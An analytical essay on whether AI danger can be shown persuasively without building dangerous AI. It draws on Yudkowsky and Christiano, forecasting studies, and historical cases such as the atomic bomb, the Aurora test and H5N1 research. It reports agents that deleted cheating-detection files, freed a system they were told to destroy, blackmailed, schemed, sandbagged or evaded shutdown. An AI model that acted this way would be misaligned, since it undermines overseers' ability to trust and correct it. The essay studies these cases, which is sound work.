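# Whether convincing demonstrations of AI danger require already-dangerous AI systems

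## The question and how to weigh a demonstration

Artificial intelligence could do great harm if people used it to attack others, or if the systems themselves came to act in ways that nobody intended and nobody could correct. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, partly because the case for them still rests on argument and on experiments in artificial conditions. Some of the people who want governments to act have therefore proposed to show them the danger. A demonstration here means deliberately showing decision-makers that a system can or will do something harmful.

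The idea of demonstrating a danger to convince people is older than AI, and so is the difficulty with it. Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb wanted to set one off in front of witnesses before any was used on a city. A weak AI system in a staged test can't hurt anyone, and an official may dismiss the test for that reason. A system that has the dangerous ability is much harder to dismiss, but then somebody has built it, and showing what it does may spread the danger. The dispute is over whether there is a useful demonstration between these two kinds.

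### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nothing a weak AI does could end the danger. He argued that the chips that train AI are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. Even if a careful developer builds only a weak, harmless system, he expected someone less careful to build a strong one soon after. The way out, in his view, is a "pivotal act", a very large action, done with a powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one (an AI that pursues goals other than those its makers intended). His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the processors on which AI runs. He does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power such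 an act would take. He concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts", because an AI that strong cannot be safe by virtue of being weak.

He also considered persuasion. He wrote that a language model that filled Twitter with scientifically literate arguments would be a fine thing, but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. That passage is not about demonstrations, but the objection applies to them too, because frightening the public does not by itself stop every reckless developer.

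The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the search for one decisive act is a mistake. Aligned AI can reduce the period of risk through several smaller contributions: speeding up alignment research, "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI", and using up the opportunities an unaligned system would otherwise exploit to grow. He also argued that existing states would rightly see a laboratory strong enough to impose a ban on everyone else as a mortal threat. He thought success through ordinary policy influence would be unusual by historical standards, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of human survival imply. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, also argued that the case for forcibly shutting down all rival projects is flawed and harms the institutions that believe it.

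In the same post, though, Christiano conceded several reasons to doubt his proposal. He expected no strong consensus that AI is catastrophically risky until existing systems already pose a meaningful risk to human survival each year. He thought it very possible that people would focus on milder, less outlandish accidents until then. He also saw a good chance that the world would respond uselessly even if everyone agreed. And he was writing about demonstrations by *aligned AI*, meaning fairly capable systems, so his reply to Yudkowsky does not show that a weak system in a staged setting can persuade anybody.

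Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about when the danger becomes visible. Yudkowsky held that many of the problems of a superintelligent system will not arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. He granted that deliberately producing such problems early would help if researchers foresaw the right ones, managed to produce them, and found solutions that still held for the later, lethal versions. He thought this was a lot to ask, and that some problems, such as an AI that sees a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers, may have no safe early form. Christiano thought this view was misleading. He argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which works against any system that hides its abilities, so a system able to do something terrible will have had predecessors able to do something slightly less terrible. He also thought researchers could study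 AI deception in advance.

The evidence since 2022 supports him on that last point, with a qualification. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could let an AI escape human control. Of the eight properties they examined, strategic deception had the broadest evidence, including several independent experiments in which models pretended to share their trainers' aims or schemed against instructions. So researchers can study early forms of deception. But Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence only "weakly plausible", because nobody could rule out that the models were matching patterns in artificial prompts. That leaves open whether the early form resembles the later one, which was Yudkowsky's doubt.

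### What the audience is looking at

A demonstration can show a capability, which is what a system can do when someone directs it to and it tries, or a disposition, which is what it tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same distinction but calls disposition "propensity". It treats tests of capability as evidence of which harms a system could cause, and tests of propensity as evidence of how likely it is to cause them. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind a change in White House policy in 2026, was about capability, while the well-known experiment in which a model blackmails a fictional executive was about disposition. One clean success is enough to prove that a capability exists, but with a disposition the audience also wants to know how often it appears and in what circumstances.

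Circumstances matter because most tests of disposition take place in a contrived setting, which researchers arrange so that the harmful behaviour is likely to appear and no one can be hurt. In August and September 2025, for example, the research group Palisade Research held a competition with prizes for examples of AI agents misbehaving, because the field needed more credible and compelling ones, according to *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025). The group received 295 entries and rewarded nine.

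The top prize went to an entry that told an agent to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a game of moving disks between stacks, by working out every move itself, with no programming. The agent wrote a short program that generated all 255 moves. When the game's anti-cheating code flagged the violation and created a file to record it, the agent tried to delete the file. This harmed nobody, and the capability involved is trivial. If the entry shows anything, it shows a disposition to break a rule and then remove the evidence. In another winning entry, an agent with the job of destroying faulty AIs released one instead, after the faulty AI pleaded and made threats. The faulty AI was a script, so only the agent under test was making choices, and it made them in a scenario somebody had written.

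Uuk and colleagues asked three questions of each study, which are just as useful to an official watching a demonstration. Does the test measure what it claims to measure (real deception, for example, rather than a memorised story about deception)? Does it cover the whole ability or only part of it? Would the result hold outside the laboratory? None of the 19 studies did well on the last question. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which are well behind the models of late 2026, so the review is a better guide to the quality of such evidence than to what AI can now do.

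How well a result applies outside the laboratory depends mostly on how much of the demonstration's setup is real. Demonstrations can be ranked on this basis into four levels.

1. The model gives information. It answers questions or writes a plan, and a person judges whether the answer would help someone do harm.
2. The model acts in a simulation. Researchers invent a company, its staff and its emails, and watch what the model does there.
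3. The model acts on real software in isolation. The programs and their flaws are genuine, but the machines belong to the testers, who keep them off the internet.
4. The model acts in the world, on computers or people outside the test.

Credibility tends to rise along the ladder because each step removes an innocent explanation. A written plan may be wrong in a detail that only a specialist would catch, or the model may have copied it from a textbook. In a simulation the plan at least has to lead to actions, but the model may have recognised the test or continued the story in the way such stories usually go. If the model breaks into real software, the break-in happened even if the model was only continuing a story, and a doubter can only object that the testers gave it a head start or that a live network has defenders. Those objections don't apply to an event in the world, though people may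 still argue over how much of the work a human did.

More realistic demonstrations also tend to be more hazardous, because the real consequences that make them convincing can hurt someone. A simulated employee cannot lose money. An isolated network is harmless as long as the testers set it up correctly and the model cannot get out. A demonstration in the real world can harm bystanders who never agreed to take part.

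That tendency has important exceptions. Information can be the most dangerous thing on the ladder. A correct and complete recipe for a pathogen, for example, is hazardous even before any model acts on it. Presenting a demonstration can also carry a risk separate from that of running the test. *The Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share, and a doubtful expert would ask to see those methods. Finally, the system can be dangerous whether or not anyone demonstrates it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, pointed out that a powerful and misaligned model could cause a loss of control during training or while its developer uses it internally. On that view, the greatest hazard of a demonstration by a dangerous system comes before the demonstration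 begins.

Uuk and colleagues concluded that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence that clearly carries over to real use, because producing it would mean letting the dangerous thing happen. They see this as a limit on the evidence, not a sign that the capability is absent. If they are right, an official who waits for such evidence would get it only from an accident.

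### How much a result should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule turns all this into arithmetic. Take the odds that a person gives to the danger before seeing a result, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the danger is real than if it is not. The product is the odds the person should give afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the danger is real) ÷ P(result if it is not)

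Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that the danger is real at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. Researchers then test a model in a contrived setting, and it misbehaves. The sceptic thinks this result had a probability of 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, because models do many odd things in contrived settings. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 999 and the sceptic now puts the probability of danger at 0.15%. A result with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 has a ratio of 10, and would move the same sceptic to odds of 10 to 999, or about 1%.

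If the danger was real, the staged result was more likely to appear than the other one (0.9 against 0.5), but it is still much weaker evidence because it is also much easier to explain if there is no danger. Moving up the ladder helps because it makes the result less likely to appear without any danger.

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Six independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 11, slightly more than the single strong result. But staged tests usually share a weakness, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied. A sceptic who believes that models play along with dramatic scenes expects the second test to come out like the first, and learns almost nothing from it. Six tests that all fail to rule out the same innocent explanation are therefore worth little more than one.

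Selection weakens the evidence further. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they warn that such a group probably contains too many striking results, since null results attract less attention. The problem is clearer in Palisade's competition, where entrants could revise their prompts until the agent misbehaved. With 295 entries, someone was likely to succeed whether or not AI is dangerous. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledged that searching for bad behaviour this way differs from finding it unprompted, and they did not test how well the winning entries worked after small changes in wording. Such a search yields an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use. This is useful to an audience that doubts the behaviour is possible, but adds little for one that already assumed it was.

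The arithmetic also requires stating clearly which danger is in question. A successful break-in may make it nearly certain that *this model can break into networks* but hardly change someone's estimate of the probability that *AI will end civilisation this century*, because many further steps lie between the two. For this reason, advocates and sceptics who have watched the same test often talk past each other.

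### What sceptics said would move them

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put more or less this question to a group of sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and eleven were worried specialists. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the worried specialists 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried specialist's fell from 25% to 20%. Both sides could summarise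 each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

Argument had achieved little, but the participants also looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The event expected to bring the two sides closest together was a finding by ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, or a similar body that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. By Bayes' rule, those medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 10, the same as for the stronger result in the example above.

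The list also included a much milder kind of evidence: at least four peer-reviewed papers, in different domains, showing by 2030 that AI models pursue the sub-goals theorists expect of almost any capable agent, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. The median forecast among sceptics in that case was 0.15%. On the institute's measure of how informative a question is, this one scored zero for the median person on both sides. One participant remarked that such a thing is not very difficult to demonstrate, which is the complaint about the denominator, that the papers would appear anyway.

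Some direct evidence supports the idea that sceptics discount laboratory curiosities and respond to real capability. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would update on real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. In their figures, two events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would have taken the median sceptic to 1.3%, and an evaluator's report, with nobody hurt, would have moved the median sceptic nearly as far.

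There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 1%. The sceptics gave it after about an hour's thought, but their median was only 0.25% on an almost identical question that they answered in about ten minutes. They also put the chance of the finding at only 1%, and consistency more or less required a low figure. Someone who now believes 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of rising above 1%, or their present estimate would already be higher. As a result, most of the expected narrowing between the camps came from the case where the evaluators find nothing and the worriers drop from 25% to about 23%. The total expected narrowing was about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. These figures also come from eleven people predicting their own reactions in 2023, and their actual reactions could differ.

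One sceptic, called James in the write-up, explained why even the replication finding might not change his mind. The answer to whether an AI had the three abilities might be "Yes, but only barely". The question didn't require an AI to be using them in the wild already, to harm anyone, or to be able to improve itself. A positive finding would also probably make people work harder on safeguards. Some of the worriers similarly said the finding would make them *less* worried, since it would mean the tests had caught the problem in time. The likelihood ratio each person assigns to a demonstration depends on what they already believe about how the world works.

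They also draw it from what their friends believe. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds, and for the worriers it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Someone with time for only one demonstration might do better to show it to the people a minister trusts than to the minister.

### Why a failed demonstration proves little

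When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, we learn that it is at least that capable, but a failure doesn't tell us the upper limit of its capability. Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at MIRI, think no amount of extra testing can solve this problem under present methods, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out the best a model can do.

On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that surround a model and let it work in steps. Without any retraining, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An official who saw only the original test would have been reassured by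 a figure that reflected the testers' methods more than the model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that results depend heavily on the particular prompts and examples used, which makes it difficult to prove with confidence that a system lacks a given dangerous capability.

Bayes' rule shows how little a failure may be worth. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous skill, and the testers would miss the skill eight times in ten if it were there. They find nothing. The observer should come down to about 8%. Had the testers been good enough to miss it only one time in twenty, the same empty result would have brought the observer down to about half of one per cent. A failed demonstration is evidence in proportion to the skill and effort behind it, which an outside audience can seldom judge. (This is also why the worriers in the forecasting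 study were entitled to relax slightly at the thought of seven years without a positive finding. That would be a long search by capable people.)

The asymmetry is greater for dispositions. A model may recognise a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Investigators sometimes set a honeypot, a situation in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. They learn something if the model does harm, but if it doesn't, they cannot tell whether it is well behaved or has noticed the trap. Barnett and Thiergart note that assessing human misuse is a bounded task, since testers only have to be better than the likely attackers at getting harmful work out of the model. With a misaligned system that acts on its own, testers would have to find everything the system itself could find.

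The same paper addresses whether weak systems can give a useful warning. The safety policies of several AI companies rely on precursors, which are lesser abilities expected to appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that this gap is not guaranteed. A single advance might produce the warning sign and the danger together, or the interval might be shorter than the time between two tests. Christiano's view that progress will be gradual, with slightly less impressive systems coming first, is plausible as a general tendency, but it does not ensure that anyone will test the right predecessor in time.

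### What would count as enough

If evidence from weak systems does little to persuade people and evidence from dangerous ones is too risky to obtain, it makes sense to ask what a demonstration would need to contain, and then look for the safest one that contains it. Several people have drawn up lists of these requirements.

Palisade's judges wanted entries that were easy to explain in two or three sentences and likely to spread. Entries were meant to show a threat a layman could grasp, keep to what current or soon-possible systems can do, and arise spontaneously, without contrived prompts. The judges also asked for genuine impact, meaning real harm or an ethical violation. The organisers rightly insisted that every entry run inside a sealed software container, but this made real harm impossible.

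One proposal on the online forums where AI-safety researchers debate was that a "sufficiently scary" demonstration should visibly be able to threaten particular leaders of several countries at once, in a way that each of them feels personally, while stopping short of a crime. It should also rely as little as possible on general intelligence, using powerful but narrow tools with just enough independent agency to make plain that the system can direct itself. This last condition is clever because it tries to frighten leaders without building a system that would justify the fear. But a perceptive leader may notice this and conclude that the danger lies in the narrow tool and whoever controls it, which is a problem governments believe they already know how to handle.

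Others on the same forums looked for behaviour with no innocent explanation, such as a model caught copying itself out of its developer's computers while bypassing security in a way that makes sense only as an escape. They contrasted this with weaker cases, such as a model that talks about escaping when prompted to. Asked what would change his mind, one researcher said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. The person who asked thought this would probably come too late.

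Such an event would be a warning shot, which is an event, planned or not, that shows a larger future danger while there is still time to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a post in favour of halting work on more powerful AI, lists eight conditions for an effective one. It must be likely to happen, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further development, and a workable policy must be ready. The "unexpected" condition repeats the point about the likelihood ratio, since an event that someone had already predicted should not change that person's mind. Suddenness is harder to achieve when progress is gradual. If AI climbs the ladder of realism in small steps, each new demonstration looks like an obvious extension of the one before, and the audience gets used to it.

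Demonstrators most easily forget the condition that AI should provoke a backlash. Suppose AI-written software lets one drone defeat ten drones running the previous best software. A general would find that entirely convincing and would ask for more money for AI. Demonstrations of danger very often demonstrate usefulness too, and this is more true the more real the capability is.

Governments might fully believe a demonstration and still not act usefully. Soares (2022) argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that governments had just lived through COVID-19 and were still not doing what was needed to prevent the next pandemic. The same objection came up in the forum debates, where the question was how a demonstration would lead the world's governments to prevent dangerous AI when they do not even ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens deadlier or more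 contagious. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they would not be surprised by a minimal or disastrously misguided response even to an almost unambiguous warning. But COVID-19 is one case, as Soares acknowledged when setting out the counterargument, and he named others in which governments may have done better, including the bans on biological weapons and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Another participant in the debate observed that the United States had already imposed a costly and disruptive policy on AI by denying training chips to China, and had done nothing comparable about dangerous virology. This shows that governments can act on AI, but the policy was meant to keep the United States ahead of a rival, not to restrain everyone.

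The most practical of the forum proposals is to settle the terms in advance. The demonstrators design the test early, describe it to the people they hope to convince, and ask them to agree that something must be done if it succeeds. A commitment to a specific action would be better still, and the same approach could apply to unplanned accidents. Before anyone knows the result, the audience has to say how probable it would be if there were no danger. Afterwards, people can easily convince themselves that they had expected it all along. The forecasting study used a similar procedure on a small scale, and it shows where problems will arise, because participants complained that the answers to some questions depended entirely on who would judge and what would count.

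It also suggests that the agreement should be about action more than belief. The sceptics would have ended at 1%, still disagreeing with the worriers about the size of the risk. But one of them said that a 1% risk is high, and another said that the policy response to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should be no different from the response to a 25% chance.

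## Demonstrations of danger before AI

Past cases make it easier to check whether audiences act on the demonstrations they see. Before AI, scientists argued over how to show governments the danger of atomic bombs, cyberattacks on power stations and a flu pandemic. In each case they struck a different balance between safe evidence and convincing evidence.

### The atomic bomb as a calculation

In 1939 most physicists who had thought about an atomic bomb considered it impractical because it seemed to need far too much uranium. The French physicist Francis Perrin had estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 40 tonnes. Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air warfare, thought the odds against a bomb were 100,000 to 1. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi Germany working in Birmingham, calculated that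 the critical mass of pure uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, was under a kilogram.

Britain set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Nobody in the country had any pure uranium-235, so a team in Liverpool experimented on ordinary uranium and got inconclusive results that tended to support Frisch and Peierls. American physicists separated a microscopic sample of pure uranium-235, and their measurements raised the estimated critical mass to about eight kilograms, which an aircraft could still easily carry.

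The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July of that year that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant capable of making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million and could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944. The members said they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". To help officials picture the blast, they described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

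They also admitted that the main principle "cannot be tested on a small scale". Below the critical mass, uranium-235 is stable and perfectly safe, so half a bomb's worth would not have exploded. Yudkowsky fears that some dangers from AI have no safe early form, and this was true of the bomb. But the committee could use harmless amounts of material to measure the quantities that went into the calculation, and other physicists could check the result.

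Even so, the report needed people to promote it. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to its members. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew to the United States in August 1941, and he told American scientists to work on nothing but the bomb. A draft of the report had meanwhile reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the draft's effect on them to its specific plans and its authors' high standing, including with President Roosevelt. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes Conant as saying that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

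Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and stressed how uncertain they were, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt authorised research but not production. A month later an American review could only estimate that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms. Roosevelt approved the work in January 1942, after the United States had entered the war.

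This evidence would fall below the lowest rung of the ladder of realism, since no bomb existed yet. Still, within months it persuaded two governments to build one. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) had argued that no shelter could protect people against a German bomb and that the best reply was a counter-threat, so production should start even if nobody intended to use the weapon. The MAUD Committee added that no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. Leaders who believed the danger therefore had a reason to acquire the bomb. Anyone hoping to restrain AI can take some encouragement from how much a good calculation backed by trusted experts achieved, but it would probably have failed if it had been used to ask governments to give something up.

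The paper was also dangerous. Frisch and Peierls had wanted secrecy because even a rumour might lead a German scientist to the same idea. Soviet spies in Britain passed the committee's findings to Moscow, and those findings helped start the Soviet bomb programme.

### The proposal to show the bomb first

By June 1945 the atomic bomb was nearly ready, and scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago proposed revealing it without killing anyone. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) suggested exploding it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations.

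The Franck Report was concerned mainly with the next war. It argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe from surprise attack, and only international control would. Dropping the bomb on Japan without warning could ruin the chance of an agreement, because other countries would hardly believe that a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it wanted it abolished. After a demonstration, America could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The report also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing would already have reduced its major cities largely to ashes.

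The same scientists wrote that even the demonstration they had proposed would be unwise if international control was unlikely. The arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after", because rivals who had been guessing would then know that a bomb could work. They estimated that other countries might need three or four years from that point to overcome the American lead. (The first Soviet test came four years later, in August 1949, though spies had helped.) Delaying the demonstration would lengthen the lead, unless leaks started the race anyway or Congress refused to pay for a weapon it had never seen.

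Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but an aide to Stimson lied to him, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson's advisers had already considered a demonstration. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* records that the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested one to them on 31 May. They rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and a warning would remove the shock of a surprise attack.

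Four leading physicists then gave their formal answer in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), writing on 16 June that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They reported that their fellow scientists were divided. Some hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives and thought that preventing war mattered more than eliminating one kind of bomb. The four leaned towards this second group and recommended using the bomb, but only after telling Russia, France and China about it. They also disclaimed any special competence in the political and military questions. Stimson's committee agreed with them on 21 June.

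Franck's group wanted to persuade governments that would have to accept inspections over many years, while the scientific panel wanted to persuade Japan's leaders to surrender at once. An explosion over an empty island might have persuaded one audience but not the other. Nobody can check the panel's prediction, because Japan surrendered only after the United States had destroyed two cities and the Soviet Union had declared war. Franck's hope was partly tested in July 1946, when the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of foreign observers, including Soviet ones. No agreement on control followed, but by then the United States had already bombed Japan, which Franck's group had expected to destroy trust.

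Everyone in this argument assumed that the demonstration would use a real bomb, so they could debate how to show the danger only after three years of work had created it.

### The Aurora test

The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, destroyed a generator to convince the electricity industry that hackers could wreck heavy machinery. It did this because earlier demonstrations of cyberattacks "were not getting decision-makers' attention", according to *18 years later* (2025), an article by the engineer Joe Weiss for the trade magazine Control Global.

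A generator on the grid must turn in step with the grid's alternating current. Relays disconnect it when there is a fault and reconnect it afterwards. If an attacker briefly disconnects the generator and reconnects it out of step, the grid wrenches its heavy shaft back into step with enormous force. Weiss stresses that this needs no malicious software, since the attacker only uses the grid's own protective equipment to do the damage. The engineers damaged a small motor this way in 2006. In March 2007 they did it to a diesel generator driven by a 5,000-horsepower engine, which shook, smoked and stopped. The test damaged fourteen of the engine's sixteen cylinders and destroyed the coupling to the generator, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* puts the cost at about $2.8 million.

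The test was unusually realistic for a staged demonstration, since it damaged a real generator. The engineers protected the rest of the laboratory's grid by attacking only from the generator's own circuit breaker. Perry Pederson, who directed the government programme behind the test, recalled in *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that he needed to "sell" the problem to people without technical training, and the test was meant for them. Those who understood the physics, he wrote, knew beforehand that they were going to destroy a generator, so for them the result had a likelihood ratio close to one and gave them almost no new evidence.

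According to Wired, the audience for the demonstration included officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy, executives from several utilities, and staff of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards. The Department of Homeland Security also had a video made for senior policymakers. Vice President Dick Cheney watched it, according to the Associated Press story that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*. When the video leaked in September 2007, the Associated Press called the machine an "enormous turbine", an exaggerated description of a diesel generator. CNN broadcast the footage but withheld some details at the government's request.

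The test wrecked a machine, yet Pederson complained seven years later that some people still called it a fake or denied there was a problem. The doubters had some grounds. CNN reported that the researchers had hacked a replica of a power plant's control system, and Pederson granted that the hack was fairly trivial for someone with the right engineering knowledge and access to substation equipment. Getting that access is a large part of any real attack. One critic quoted by Computerworld said Aurora was either an expensive demonstration with exaggerated results or a serious weakness that nobody had fixed in seven years.

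Good evidence supports the second reading. In June 2007 NERC sent utilities a non-binding advisory on how to protect themselves. House committees held hearings on the grid's weaknesses, including *The Cyber Threat to Control Systems* in October 2007. According to *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, the federal regulator had audited 30 utilities by September 2008 and found that only two or three had adequately dealt with the problem. Kelliher (2008), who chaired the regulator, explained in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats* that it could not simply order repairs. It could approve and enforce standards only after NERC had proposed them through an open process in which the industry took part. His head of reliability asked Congress for power to impose mandatory measures, Defense Daily reported. Congress gave emergency powers over grid security to the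 Secretary of Energy in December 2015, more than eight years after the test.

A lack of remedies does not explain the delay. Pederson recalls that the Defense Department helped a private company develop a protective device, which went on sale within months. When the department looked for utilities to install and monitor such devices in 2012 and 2013, only two took part. Weiss and colleagues tried another live demonstration at a conference in 2016, and Weiss still describes interest as low. He is a consultant in this field and has campaigned on Aurora for years, so his account is not neutral, but the regulator's audit is consistent with his complaint. Utilities may have judged, reasonably or not, that few attackers would bother.

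Aurora convinced many of the senior government officials it was made for, but they did not own the generators. The companies that did would have had to pay for protection against an attack that none of them had suffered. Secrecy probably made them more reluctant, because engineers who doubted the video could not examine the details. In 2014 the government released more than 800 pages of those details, apparently by mistake, in reply to a request about an unrelated hack also called Aurora.

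### Bird flu that spreads through the air

The Idaho engineers destroyed their own machine, but the virologists who caused an uproar in late 2011 created a new hazard to show that it could exist.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from one person to another, and some experts doubted that it ever could. Two teams partly funded by the US government, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The experiments showed that the virus could become airborne in a mammal, but not how likely this was in nature or how the altered strains would behave in humans. Neither altered virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

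In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Critics feared that someone would copy the experiments or that a virus would escape, and thought the benefits too small to justify either risk. The researchers and their supporters replied that health authorities needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and that the world had to learn that an H5N1 pandemic was possible. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

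The dispute over publication was hard to resolve because virologists who doubted the result could not have checked it without the methods, which were what critics feared. Doubters remained unpersuaded by Aurora because its details were kept secret. The flu papers left doubters little to dispute, but they also made the details available to everyone else.

Governments responded mostly by regulating experiments of this kind. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The flu dispute contributed, but the immediate cause was a series of accidents that year at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. The pause ended in December 2017, and case-by-case review replaced it. A Senate bill in 2021 would have permanently ended federal funding, but it stalled. In May 2025 a presidential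 order again suspended funding for "dangerous" research of this type while officials wrote a new policy.

### Do warning shots change anything?

Soares drew his pessimism about warning shots from pandemic policy. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to treat it as a practice run. He argued that banning gain-of-function research should be much easier, because its economic support amounts to a few researchers who find it interesting, while AI has vast commercial interests behind it and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is harder to follow. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

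His argument assumes that a government able to do something difficult can also do something easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that governments are "weird like that", competent at one thing and hopeless at another that looks simpler. Another respondent pointed out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since many states had strong reasons to want a bomb. Others answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop that spread and could pressure smaller countries. No comparable pair of governments is now trying to restrain AI.

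COVID-19 may not have warned anyone about laboratories. If officials believed the virus came from animals, the pandemic gave them no reason to ban experiments. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied with the good point that governments also neglected to invest in vaccines, which help against a virus from any source. President Biden's main spending bill did lose about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness.

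Critics of Soares offered precedents in which people acted before a catastrophe. Governments and companies repaired their computers before the year 2000, when software that stored only two digits of the year might have failed. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union. Governments also pay astronomers to track asteroids that might hit the Earth. These cases refute the idea that governments never act on a forecast. But nobody wanted to keep the date bug or makes money from asteroids, and the owners of the Soviet weapons accepted payment to give them up, whereas AI companies and their customers very much want more powerful AI. One participant recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked into past bans, said in summary that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

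The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger replied that they expected a warning shot to move AI companies and the researchers inside them, who could shift effort to safety without a treaty. Moving governments had never been their main hope. Their expectation is plausible, and the pandemic is little evidence for or against it. Flu researchers halted their own experiments in 2012, well before any government paused funding, although they resumed after about a year.

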